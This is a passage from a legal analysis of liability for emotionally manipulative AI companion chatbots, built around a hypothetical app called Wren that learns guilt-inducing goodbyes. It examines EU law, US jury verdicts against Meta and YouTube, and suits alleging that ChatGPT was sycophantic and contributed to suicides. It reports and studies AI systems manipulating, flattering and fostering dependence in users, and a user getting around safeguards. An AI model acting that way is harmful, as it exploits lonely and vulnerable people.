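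The company would reply that these people were lonely before they downloaded the app. The guidelines partly support this, since a provider isn't responsible for harm caused by outside events it couldn't foresee or control, such as a depression that began with trouble elsewhere in a user's life. But loneliness is one of the main reasons people want a companion app, so the company could hardly claim that lonely users were unforeseeable. The regulator would need to show only a plausible link between the goodbyes and the harm, and could act before anyone was hurt if serious harm was reasonably likely.

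A therapy chatbot that has learned to encourage a user's drinking is a much easier case, because it closely resembles the Commission's well-being chatbot and the threat to health is obvious.

### Children and other vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It too covers both objectives and effects and requires significant harm. But it omits the word "purposefully", and a regulator needn't show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

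The Commission says loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), whereas a lonely 15-year-old, or an adult with a long-term mental illness that amounts to a disability, could come under Article 5(1)(b). One of the Commission's examples is a system that imitates human emotions and fosters an unhealthy attachment in children.

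The provider's knowledge can matter here too. The Commission says that a system that disadvantages poor people only because its training data is biased doesn't automatically exploit them. But the provider does exploit them if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause them significant harm, and doesn't correct it. By analogy, Wren's company would be in a worse position after the forty complaints, at least if some had come from children or their parents.

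### Consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 does not require significant harm, so it could cover goodbyes that the AI Act doesn't. Under its general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer.

Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of a business, in line with honest market practice and good faith. Wren's company could not show that its emotional tactics were honest just by pointing out that most of the popular companion apps tested in 2025 also used such tactics when people said goodbye. The directive also allows courts to stop an unfair practice without proof that the company acted intentionally or carelessly.

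European law tests a practice against the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. That consumer may still feel guilty about leaving a chatbot, since the Court of Justice accepted in 2024, in a case involving the lender Compass Banca, that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. The test isn't statistical, so a regulator needn't prove that some percentage of users gave in. If a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, and the business could reasonably be expected to foresee this, the test uses the average member of that group instead.

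The directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices. A practice can be aggressive if the business exploits a position of power to pressure a consumer, and one relevant factor is whether it exploits a serious misfortune "of which the trader is aware". Suppose a user tells the chatbot Wren that her husband has died, and Wren later writes that it can't bear to be left alone too. The conversation is stored on the company's servers, but nobody at the company has read it. It is unclear whether the company is "aware" of something that only its software has processed.

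More basically, the directive protects only economic decisions. A user who cancels her subscription, or decides not to, is clearly making one. The Commission's 2021 guidance also counts continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, so coming back to Wren could qualify too. But that guidance, like the guidelines on the AI Act, isn't binding. The directive also offers little to someone whose main loss wasn't economic, such as time with friends.

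### Dark patterns and addictive design on platforms

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act seems to fit this problem because it doesn't mention intent. It forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.

But Article 25 has two large gaps. First, it covers only online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store content for their users and spread it to the public. Instagram is one, and an app where people publish characters for others to chat with might be too. Wren only holds private conversations, so it probably isn't. Second, Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers, which excludes much of what a company might do to its paying customers.

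The European Commission has mostly pursued addictive design through a different part of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In May 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into Meta, partly over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a programme that gave people points for activities such as watching videos.

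In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, citing features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how often people opened the app. Wren's company treats a very similar number as a sign of success. The finding isn't final, though, and the duties it concerns apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

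### The law in late 2026

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the ban on manipulation in place and added a ban on sexual images, which took effect on 2 December. Parliament approved the amendments in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, a year after its bans began to apply. It also found that responsibility for enforcing the bans was divided. Ireland's draft law, for example, splits it among several bodies, including the central bank, the media regulator and the data protection authority. Anyone may complain about a suspected violation, but a Wren user might struggle to work out which body to complain to.

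The proposed Digital Fairness Act would fit Wren better. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would forbid any business with an online interface from "designing, organising or operating" it in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This would close both gaps in Article 25, which applies only to platforms and leaves out practices that consumer law covers.

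The wording suits unintended manipulation because "likely" sets a standard based on effects, and "operating" would cover a company that runs a chatbot whose reproaches nobody designed. Unlike the AI Act, this rule doesn't require significant harm. The company could still argue that a conversation isn't an interface, but a court might well follow the Digital Services Act, which defines an online interface as any software, including apps.

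The proposal would also expand which consumers count as vulnerable. The present directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The new text would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a person's judgement, which could include bereavement and perhaps severe loneliness. The proposal would also let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread violations.

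In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas, including rules on addictive design, but question its scope and coherence. They also leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough from AI agents. Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the text, and the rules would apply only twelve months after the law enters into force, so they can't help any Wren user before the end of 2027.

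## How have courts judged products built to hold attention?

An American who used Wren could sue the company without waiting for a regulator to act. Tort law lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wronged them, and most of its rules don't require proof that anyone meant to hurt them. In 2026 a jury applied these rules for the first time to apps that keep people scrolling and watching, and families suing OpenAI are making similar arguments about ChatGPT.

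### Negligence, defective design and failure to warn

A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would in its position and someone suffers harm as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this, under which skipping a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose reading 200 of Wren's goodbyes before a release costs $400 in wages, and skipping this check creates a 1% chance of a user suffering harm worth $100,000. P × L is $1,000, which is more than $400, so the company should have read them. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but the formula shows why skipping a cheap check is hard to excuse.

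Strict liability depends on the product, not on how careful its makers were. California courts use two tests for a defective design, both from a 1978 case about an injured loader operator. Under one, the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way.

Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and what consumers would have lost with it. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Many other states leave the burden of proof with the plaintiff and require her to identify a reasonable alternative design.

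A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger they wouldn't notice. In California, even strict liability for failure to warn covers only risks that experts knew about or could have discovered at the time. Published experiments like the one by Williams and colleagues therefore strengthen a plaintiff's case against a company that releases a chatbot afterward.

### Is Wren's design defective?

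An ordinary user expects a companion app to be warm, and perhaps a little clingy, but is unlikely to expect one trained in a way that favoured making her feel guilty. Relying on users' expectations is a problem, though, because they can fall. If every companion app pleads with people who are leaving, users may come to expect it.

California courts also reserve the consumer expectations test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors can see without an expert that a therapy chatbot shouldn't encourage a drinker to drink, but they would probably need one to judge whether a year of reproachful goodbyes can make someone dependent. A court would therefore be more likely to apply the risk-benefit test to Wren.

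The plaintiff would then have to identify the design she is challenging. If she points to the sentence "Already? I suppose I'll just wait here", the company can reply that nobody designed it. She would do better to point to the filter, which the company chose, and compare it with other signals the company could have used. Chai's trial would help her show that another signal was commercially feasible, but she would still need evidence that it was safer.

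It would be odd to count return visits made out of guilt as a benefit of the design, though the company might object that it would lose those visits without the reproachful goodbyes.

Most Wren users' claims would fail because they haven't suffered the kind of injury tort law covers. Courts rarely compensate mild distress, and product liability generally doesn't extend to purely financial losses such as subscription fees. A user who became seriously depressed would have a better claim.

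### The first verdict against Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in the first social media trial, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial began.

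In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court dismissed the strict liability claims because she thought the doctrine fitted social media badly, but she let the negligence claims continue. The jury therefore didn't have to decide whether Instagram was a defective product. In similar suits, also in 2023, the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers instead assessed the apps feature by feature and allowed some product claims, including claims about weak parental controls.

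On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles Superior Court jury found that Meta had been negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, K.G.M. (*Verdict Form — Meta*, 2026). The jurors also found that Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users wouldn't realise this. They found that a reasonable company would have warned users, that Meta hadn't done so adequately, and that this failure was also a substantial factor in the harm. They reached the same findings about Google's YouTube (*Verdict Form — YouTube*, 2026). According to Good Morning America, ten of the twelve jurors agreed on every question.

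The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of it and Google for 30%. It added $3 million in punitive damages, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). If the verdict stands, Meta owes $4.2 million in total and Google owes $1.8 million.

None of the seven questions required that anyone wanted K.G.M. to become addicted. The word "operation" would also help someone suing Wren's company, because it covers what a company does after launch, such as retraining a chatbot twenty times without reading the chatbot's output. But the analogy is imperfect, because people at Meta and YouTube chose to build infinite scroll and autoplay and could see what those features did, whereas Wren's company chose only a filter.

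On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict*, 2026). A decision on appeal could bind other courts, unlike a jury's verdict.

Later cases in the same litigation have added little. A second plaintiff, a Florida minor, dropped his claims against Meta in July. The next trial, over two teenagers' depression, anxiety and eating disorders, ended in settlements soon after it started. Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap then settled (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

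### What the companies knew

K.G.M. could have won compensation by showing only that the companies should have known about the danger. To win punitive damages, which made up half of the award, she had to prove that they had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. In *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, the jurors found "clear and convincing evidence" that both companies had done so.

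Under California law, malice includes not only intent to harm but also despicable conduct by someone who consciously disregards other people's safety. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from lawyers on K.G.M.'s side, quotes Kuhl's ruling on malice. She found substantial evidence that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for its young users, and that YouTube had put profits ahead of safety concerns about minors.

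Internal research is the usual evidence of such disregard. A filing in the federal litigation, unsealed in November 2025, describes a Meta study called Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried the result. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Even a flawed study can show that a company was alerted to a risk, though it is weaker evidence that the risk was real.

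Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the jury a more innocent explanation for why people return to a product. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* quotes him asking why people would "keep using the product" if they weren't having a good experience. The jury evidently didn't accept this as a complete answer. OpenAI's spokesperson gave much the same reason for tracking how often users return.

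Because of the forty complaints, Wren's company could owe punitive damages as well as compensation. California allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, a director or a manager with real power over its policies acted with the necessary disregard, or approved of someone else doing so. The support worker's knowledge wouldn't be enough, but the head of product's probably would, since she decides which version users get.

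### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, accusing Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Meta's state of mind mattered more here than in Los Angeles because New Mexico allows these civil penalties only for wilful violations.

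In August, after a second phase of the trial, a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million more for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts the total at $942 million. Both sums are court judgments, and Meta said it would appeal.

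The other states' case against Meta went to trial in the federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The states alleged that Meta had knowingly designed features that encouraged compulsive use by young people, and had misled the public about the risks. In a pretrial order, *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2026), the court noted that neither side had identified the actual statements at issue in the deception claims, and it told the states to do so.

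Meta settled eight days into the trial. The settlement resolved claims from parties including 47 states, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Other reports put its value at $18 billion, but Meta may pay less. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) says Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms. News From The States puts the guaranteed amount at about $12.7 billion.

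Meta also agreed to give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and to block their use between midnight and 6 a.m. Most of the terms last ten years. Meta will tighten the daily limit only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable measures, arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This argument serves Meta's interests, but any company that gives up engagement while its competitors don't does face a real difficulty.

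The settlement still needed the court's approval when the California Attorney General announced it. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

### Section 230 and free speech

Meta and Google's main defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Kuhl ruled that it didn't cover the companies' own design choices. She had told the jurors that they couldn't hold a company liable for allowing third-party content on its platform, or even for recommending it to K.G.M., according to instructions quoted in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, a critical article from the think tank AEI.

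A company can measure autoplay's effect separately from that of content by showing similar users the same posts with autoplay on or off. Critics doubt that design and content can be separated so neatly, since nobody would scroll for hours through posts that bored them. But Kuhl found substantial evidence that the design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

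Courts may be more willing to award money than to order product changes. The New Mexico judge declined to order Meta to change its algorithms, partly because of Section 230, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

Section 230 should protect chatbots less well, because it covers information from somebody else, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have already rejected the defence for chatbots. An app such as Character.ai might have a better argument where a user wrote the character's description, though the app's model still writes what the character says.

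The companies also relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes Kuhl's answer that YouTube's features could create addiction regardless of the "expression" they delivered. This answer is harder to give about a chatbot. Unlike autoplay, a reproachful goodbye consists only of words, so a court that penalises it is penalising what the chatbot said.

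However, the company weakens its claim that the goodbyes express its views if it also says that nobody intended them or that it didn't know they existed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms as speakers when they arrange posts according to their own standards. It left open what happens when an algorithm responds solely to how users behave, as Wren's filter did. The company could still invoke its users' right to hear what they choose, which doesn't depend on what the company intended. A plaintiff could partly avoid these defenses by challenging the filter and the lack of checks rather than the wording of the goodbyes.

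In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let claims over a companion chatbot go forward in 2025. The judge treated the app as a product and declined at that stage to call its output protected speech.

### Causation and the user's own conduct

Meta argued that K.G.M.'s problems had other sources, including a turbulent home life. That didn't defeat her claim, because a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause. The jurors divided all of the responsibility between Meta and YouTube, as the verdict form required. The form had no line for K.G.M. or her family.

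Suicide makes causation harder to prove. Courts have traditionally treated it as a person's own free act, which breaks the link between someone else's negligence and the death. In 1960 a California appeal court accepted an exception where negligence had caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. If the defendant had intended to cause serious mental distress, the court required only that the distress be a substantial factor in the death. Families suing over a chatbot can make most of their case without proving intent, but proving it would make causation easier to establish.

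Blaming the user seldom defeats a claim completely. In California, a plaintiff who was partly at fault normally has her damages reduced by her share of the fault, and courts judge a child's conduct by what they would expect of a child that age. A user's misuse of a product helps the company's defence mainly when the company couldn't have foreseen it. Companies can easily foresee that a lonely person will tell a companion app about suicidal thoughts, or that a teenager will ignore the terms of use.

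### The private suits against OpenAI

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate lawsuits about ChatGPT from several California counties so that one court could manage them. There are twelve suits according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), and thirteen according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). They are now called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases and concern GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs.

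The plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for product liability and unfair competition. According to *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, they accuse the company of knowingly releasing a version of ChatGPT that was sycophantic, psychologically manipulative and addictive. Proof that OpenAI knew this matters for punitive damages, but a strict liability claim can succeed without it. A jury could therefore believe OpenAI's account that nobody planned the flattery and still find the design defective.

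The plaintiffs can also point to GPT-5 as an obvious safer design, because OpenAI later made it less validating than GPT-4o. California lets jurors hear about later improvements like this in a strict liability case, though not as proof of negligence. OpenAI could reply that it didn't yet know how to build GPT-5 when it released GPT-4o, and that many users wanted the older model back.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI. They say ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke the company's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. It also invoked Section 230. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI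 released its widely criticised April update, so his parents have to show that earlier versions were unsafe.

The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI had built in a precaution that often worked as intended, but also that the software repeatedly detected that a boy was in danger and kept the conversation going.

Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that it led Mathias to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. Such a count shows how persistently a theme recurred, but the family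 will also have to show how the conversations affected him.

In early December 2026, it was still unsettled whether California law would hold OpenAI responsible for any of these deaths. The coordination order decided only where and how the cases would proceed.

The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his paranoia, is pursuing a related suit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt it in favor of the state proceedings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he refused, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which specific risks the company knew about. OpenAI may have known that ChatGPT could endanger suicidal users without knowing that it could make someone dangerous to others, so evidence that wins one family's case may not be enough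 for another's.

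## How do duties divide between the model's developer and the product's deployer?

Most of the companies that courts have judged so far built and ran their own products. Wren's company licenses its model from a developer, so both companies could be liable for the reproachful goodbyes, and each has a reason to blame the other. The developer sold a general-purpose model that other customers use to write novels or tax advice. The deployer never saw how the developer trained it.

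### When a supplier answers for its customers' deception

Under "means and instrumentalities" liability, the FTC can pursue a company that supplies the tools for somebody else's deception, even if that company never deals with the public. The FTC set out its current view of this rule in December 2025, when it cancelled a settlement with Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The FTC had alleged in 2024 that some subscribers used one of the tool's features to generate tens of thousands of customer reviews, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering that feature. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* describes the cancellation as very unusual.

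The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers.
- The supplier's product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The FTC decided that Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr hadn't written any deceptive marketing itself, and its feature had an honest use, since a real customer could edit the draft into a real review. Rytr's records showed that some people had generated thousands of reviews. But the original complaint didn't allege that anyone had published one, or that Rytr knew or should have known these people were deceiving anyone. The FTC argued that if Rytr were liable, the makers of pencils and typewriters would be too. It also rejected the unfairness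 claim, because the complaint contained no evidence that consumers had been hurt.

The order is weaker authority than a court ruling. The FTC had only two commissioners at the time, and the White House had told it to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. Rytr agreed, so nobody argued the other side. A later FTC could reverse the decision, and Hogan Lovells suggests that state regulators may become more active in the meantime.

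The last of the three situations matters most for a model developer. A general-purpose model has so many honest uses that the FTC is unlikely to call it inherently deceptive, so the developer's liability depends on what it knows about its customers. When OpenAI supplied Replika's model, some OpenAI staff knew that users were becoming emotionally dependent on the app. That knowledge alone wouldn't have made OpenAI liable, because the FTC would have needed to show that OpenAI had reason to expect Replika to break the law.

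### Does the rule fit a model that does the manipulating?

The comparison with pencils doesn't fit Wren. The rule assumes a customer who uses a tool to deceive people, but Wren's model composed the reproachful goodbyes itself, and nobody at the deployer knew about them.

It could still apply, because Wren's company could break Section 5 without intending to, and the developer could have reason to know that it would. If an engineer at the developer had helped set up the filter, had read the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and had said nothing, the developer would seem to have had reason to know. But the developer would be liable only if Wren's company had violated Section 5, and the FTC would have trouble proving that because a pang of guilt isn't usually a substantial injury.

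The FTC could also treat the developer's own conduct as the unfair practice. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Neovi, whose website created and sent cheques for its users without adequately verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters supplied the details, but the court held that Neovi itself caused the harm. A developer whose model writes the manipulative sentence is more like Neovi than like a company that only sells a writing tool. The FTC would still have to prove substantial injury, and the Rytr order suggests that the current commissioners would want firm evidence of it.

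### Suppliers of components

An injured user would rely on a different rule, which courts developed for companies that make parts for other companies' products. A component maker is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it was substantially involved in integrating a sound component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise, the company that assembled the product is responsible. Under this rule, a supplier does not have to vet every product that contains its parts.

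*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this rule on a language model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.ai's app. She sued the company and Google, where Character.ai's founders had developed a language model called LaMDA. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the founders then left to start Character.ai. In 2023 Google began supplying Character.ai with computing services. A year later it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

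Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let the claims against Google continue. She reasoned in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) that Google wouldn't be a component supplier if Character.ai had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's specialised chips. If those allegations were true, Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. Conway contrasted this with an earlier case in which it wasn't enough that a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn.

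The alleged defect was that the model behaved too much like a person. Characters stuttered, said "uhm" and often insisted that they were human. This is awkward for developers, because every model trained on human writing can imitate people. Conway also limited the product claims to defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed. She didn't have to decide whether a guilt trip counts as a defect or an idea.

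Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.ai. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so even recklessness isn't enough. Conway thought Garcia's allegations could support the claim, because Google's own researchers had studied how its models might endanger users. As in consumer protection law, a developer that looks for risks produces evidence against itself. Ignorance isn't a full defence, though, because a component maker can be liable for a defect it didn't know about.

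The ruling threatens an ordinary developer less than it may seem to. Conway had to assume that everything Garcia alleged was true. She also treated Google's services as tailored to Character.ai's needs, and contrasted them with Twitter's services in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2023, which were offered to everyone, including terrorists. Wren's developer looks more like Twitter, because it sells the same access to thousands of customers on the same terms. Google and Character.ai agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether that component was defective.

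### Who answers for what under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, and Wren's company is the provider of a system built on it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that in such cases the developer keeps the duties that concern the model, and the downstream company takes on those that concern the system. The developer must, for example, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do. Wren's company must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, and must comply with the ban on manipulation in its app.

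Wren's company also fine-tunes the model, so it may have become a model provider too. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, but the European Commission's non-binding guidelines do. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

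Wren's company is far below that threshold. Suppose the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the company fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens in each of its twenty rounds. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The twenty rounds total 1 billion tokens, so they take about one fifteen-thousandth of the computing power used in the original training. The company would need to use about 5,000 times as much to reach one third of the original.

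Yet those twenty rounds turned a rare behavior into one that appears in almost half of all goodbyes. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of whether a model has learned to manipulate people. The ban on manipulation still applies to Wren's company, whether or not it crosses the threshold.

The ban fits less well when the developer's training produced the manipulation, because the ban covers AI systems, and a model licensed to others isn't a complete system. The ban would most clearly apply to Wren's company, which had no part in the training. The developer would answer mainly under the rules for models, unless it also ran its own chatbot.

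### Manipulation as a systemic risk

Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show they meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, which names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always consider. The other three concern cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and biological and similar weapons.

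The code's description of harmful manipulation doesn't fit Wren well, though. It covers strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Lawmakers and experts were evidently thinking of propaganda. A model that flatters hundreds of millions of people might qualify because of its scale, but "strategic" raises the same difficulty as "purposefully" in the AI Act, since nobody planned the flattery. A model that mistreats 2% of a small app's users probably wouldn't qualify.

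Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories must also divide responsibility among their own staff, which matters at a company like OpenAI that is both developer and deployer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. The people in these roles must have enough money, staff, computing power and access to information. A company that followed the code would at least have to name an owner for a risk like the one OpenAI's testers noticed before the April 2025 update.

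Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

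### The new Product Liability Directive

An injured user can't collect damages under the AI Act, but may soon be able to under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products, which now include software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

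Wren's company is the manufacturer of the app. The developer is the manufacturer of a component, and is also liable if a defect in the model made the app defective. A user could claim the full amount from either company, and neither could reduce what it owes her by blaming the other. She wouldn't have to find out whether the goodbyes came from the model or the filter before choosing whom to sue.

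The developer isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product, or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the developer. It would argue that an occasional reproachful line is harmless in a novel and became dangerous only in a companion app that selected for such lines. Wren's company has no equivalent defence, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it chose to build in.

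Fine-tuning makes it less clear who counts as the manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and offers it to the public, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. But a modification counts as within the original manufacturer's control if that manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service and runs the training on its own computers seems to consent. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download may not, because the preamble says that merely making it technically possible to integrate a component isn't consent. No court has ruled on how these rules apply to a model.

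The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company built a companion app today on a free, open-source model like GPT-J, which Chai used, an injured user could probably claim only against the app's maker.

The user must also have suffered death, injury, property damage or loss of data, and psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. Wasted subscription fees don't count. The preamble says that information isn't a product, so a company might argue that a goodbye is only information. A user could reply, as Garcia did, that she is complaining about how the software works. Companies can also escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The research published since 2024 weakens that defence for a company that trains on approval or retention.

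Only the companies know how they trained the model, so the user gets help with evidence. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order them to disclose relevant documents, and if they refuse, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

These rules need national laws to take effect. In August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a user generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company. Wren also went on sale before December 2026, so a later version would be covered only if retraining had substantially modified the app. Courts will also have to decide whether it had.

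For claims outside the Directive, users depend on ordinary national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview by Jahangir (2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

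### What contracts and usage policies can shift

A licence can settle which company finally pays, but it can't take away a user's claim. Suppose a court awards a depressed user €100,000 and she collects it all from Wren's company. The company could then try to recover some of it from the developer. If the licence caps the developer's liability at €10,000, and the cap is valid, Wren's company bears at least €90,000 even if the developer caused most of the harm.

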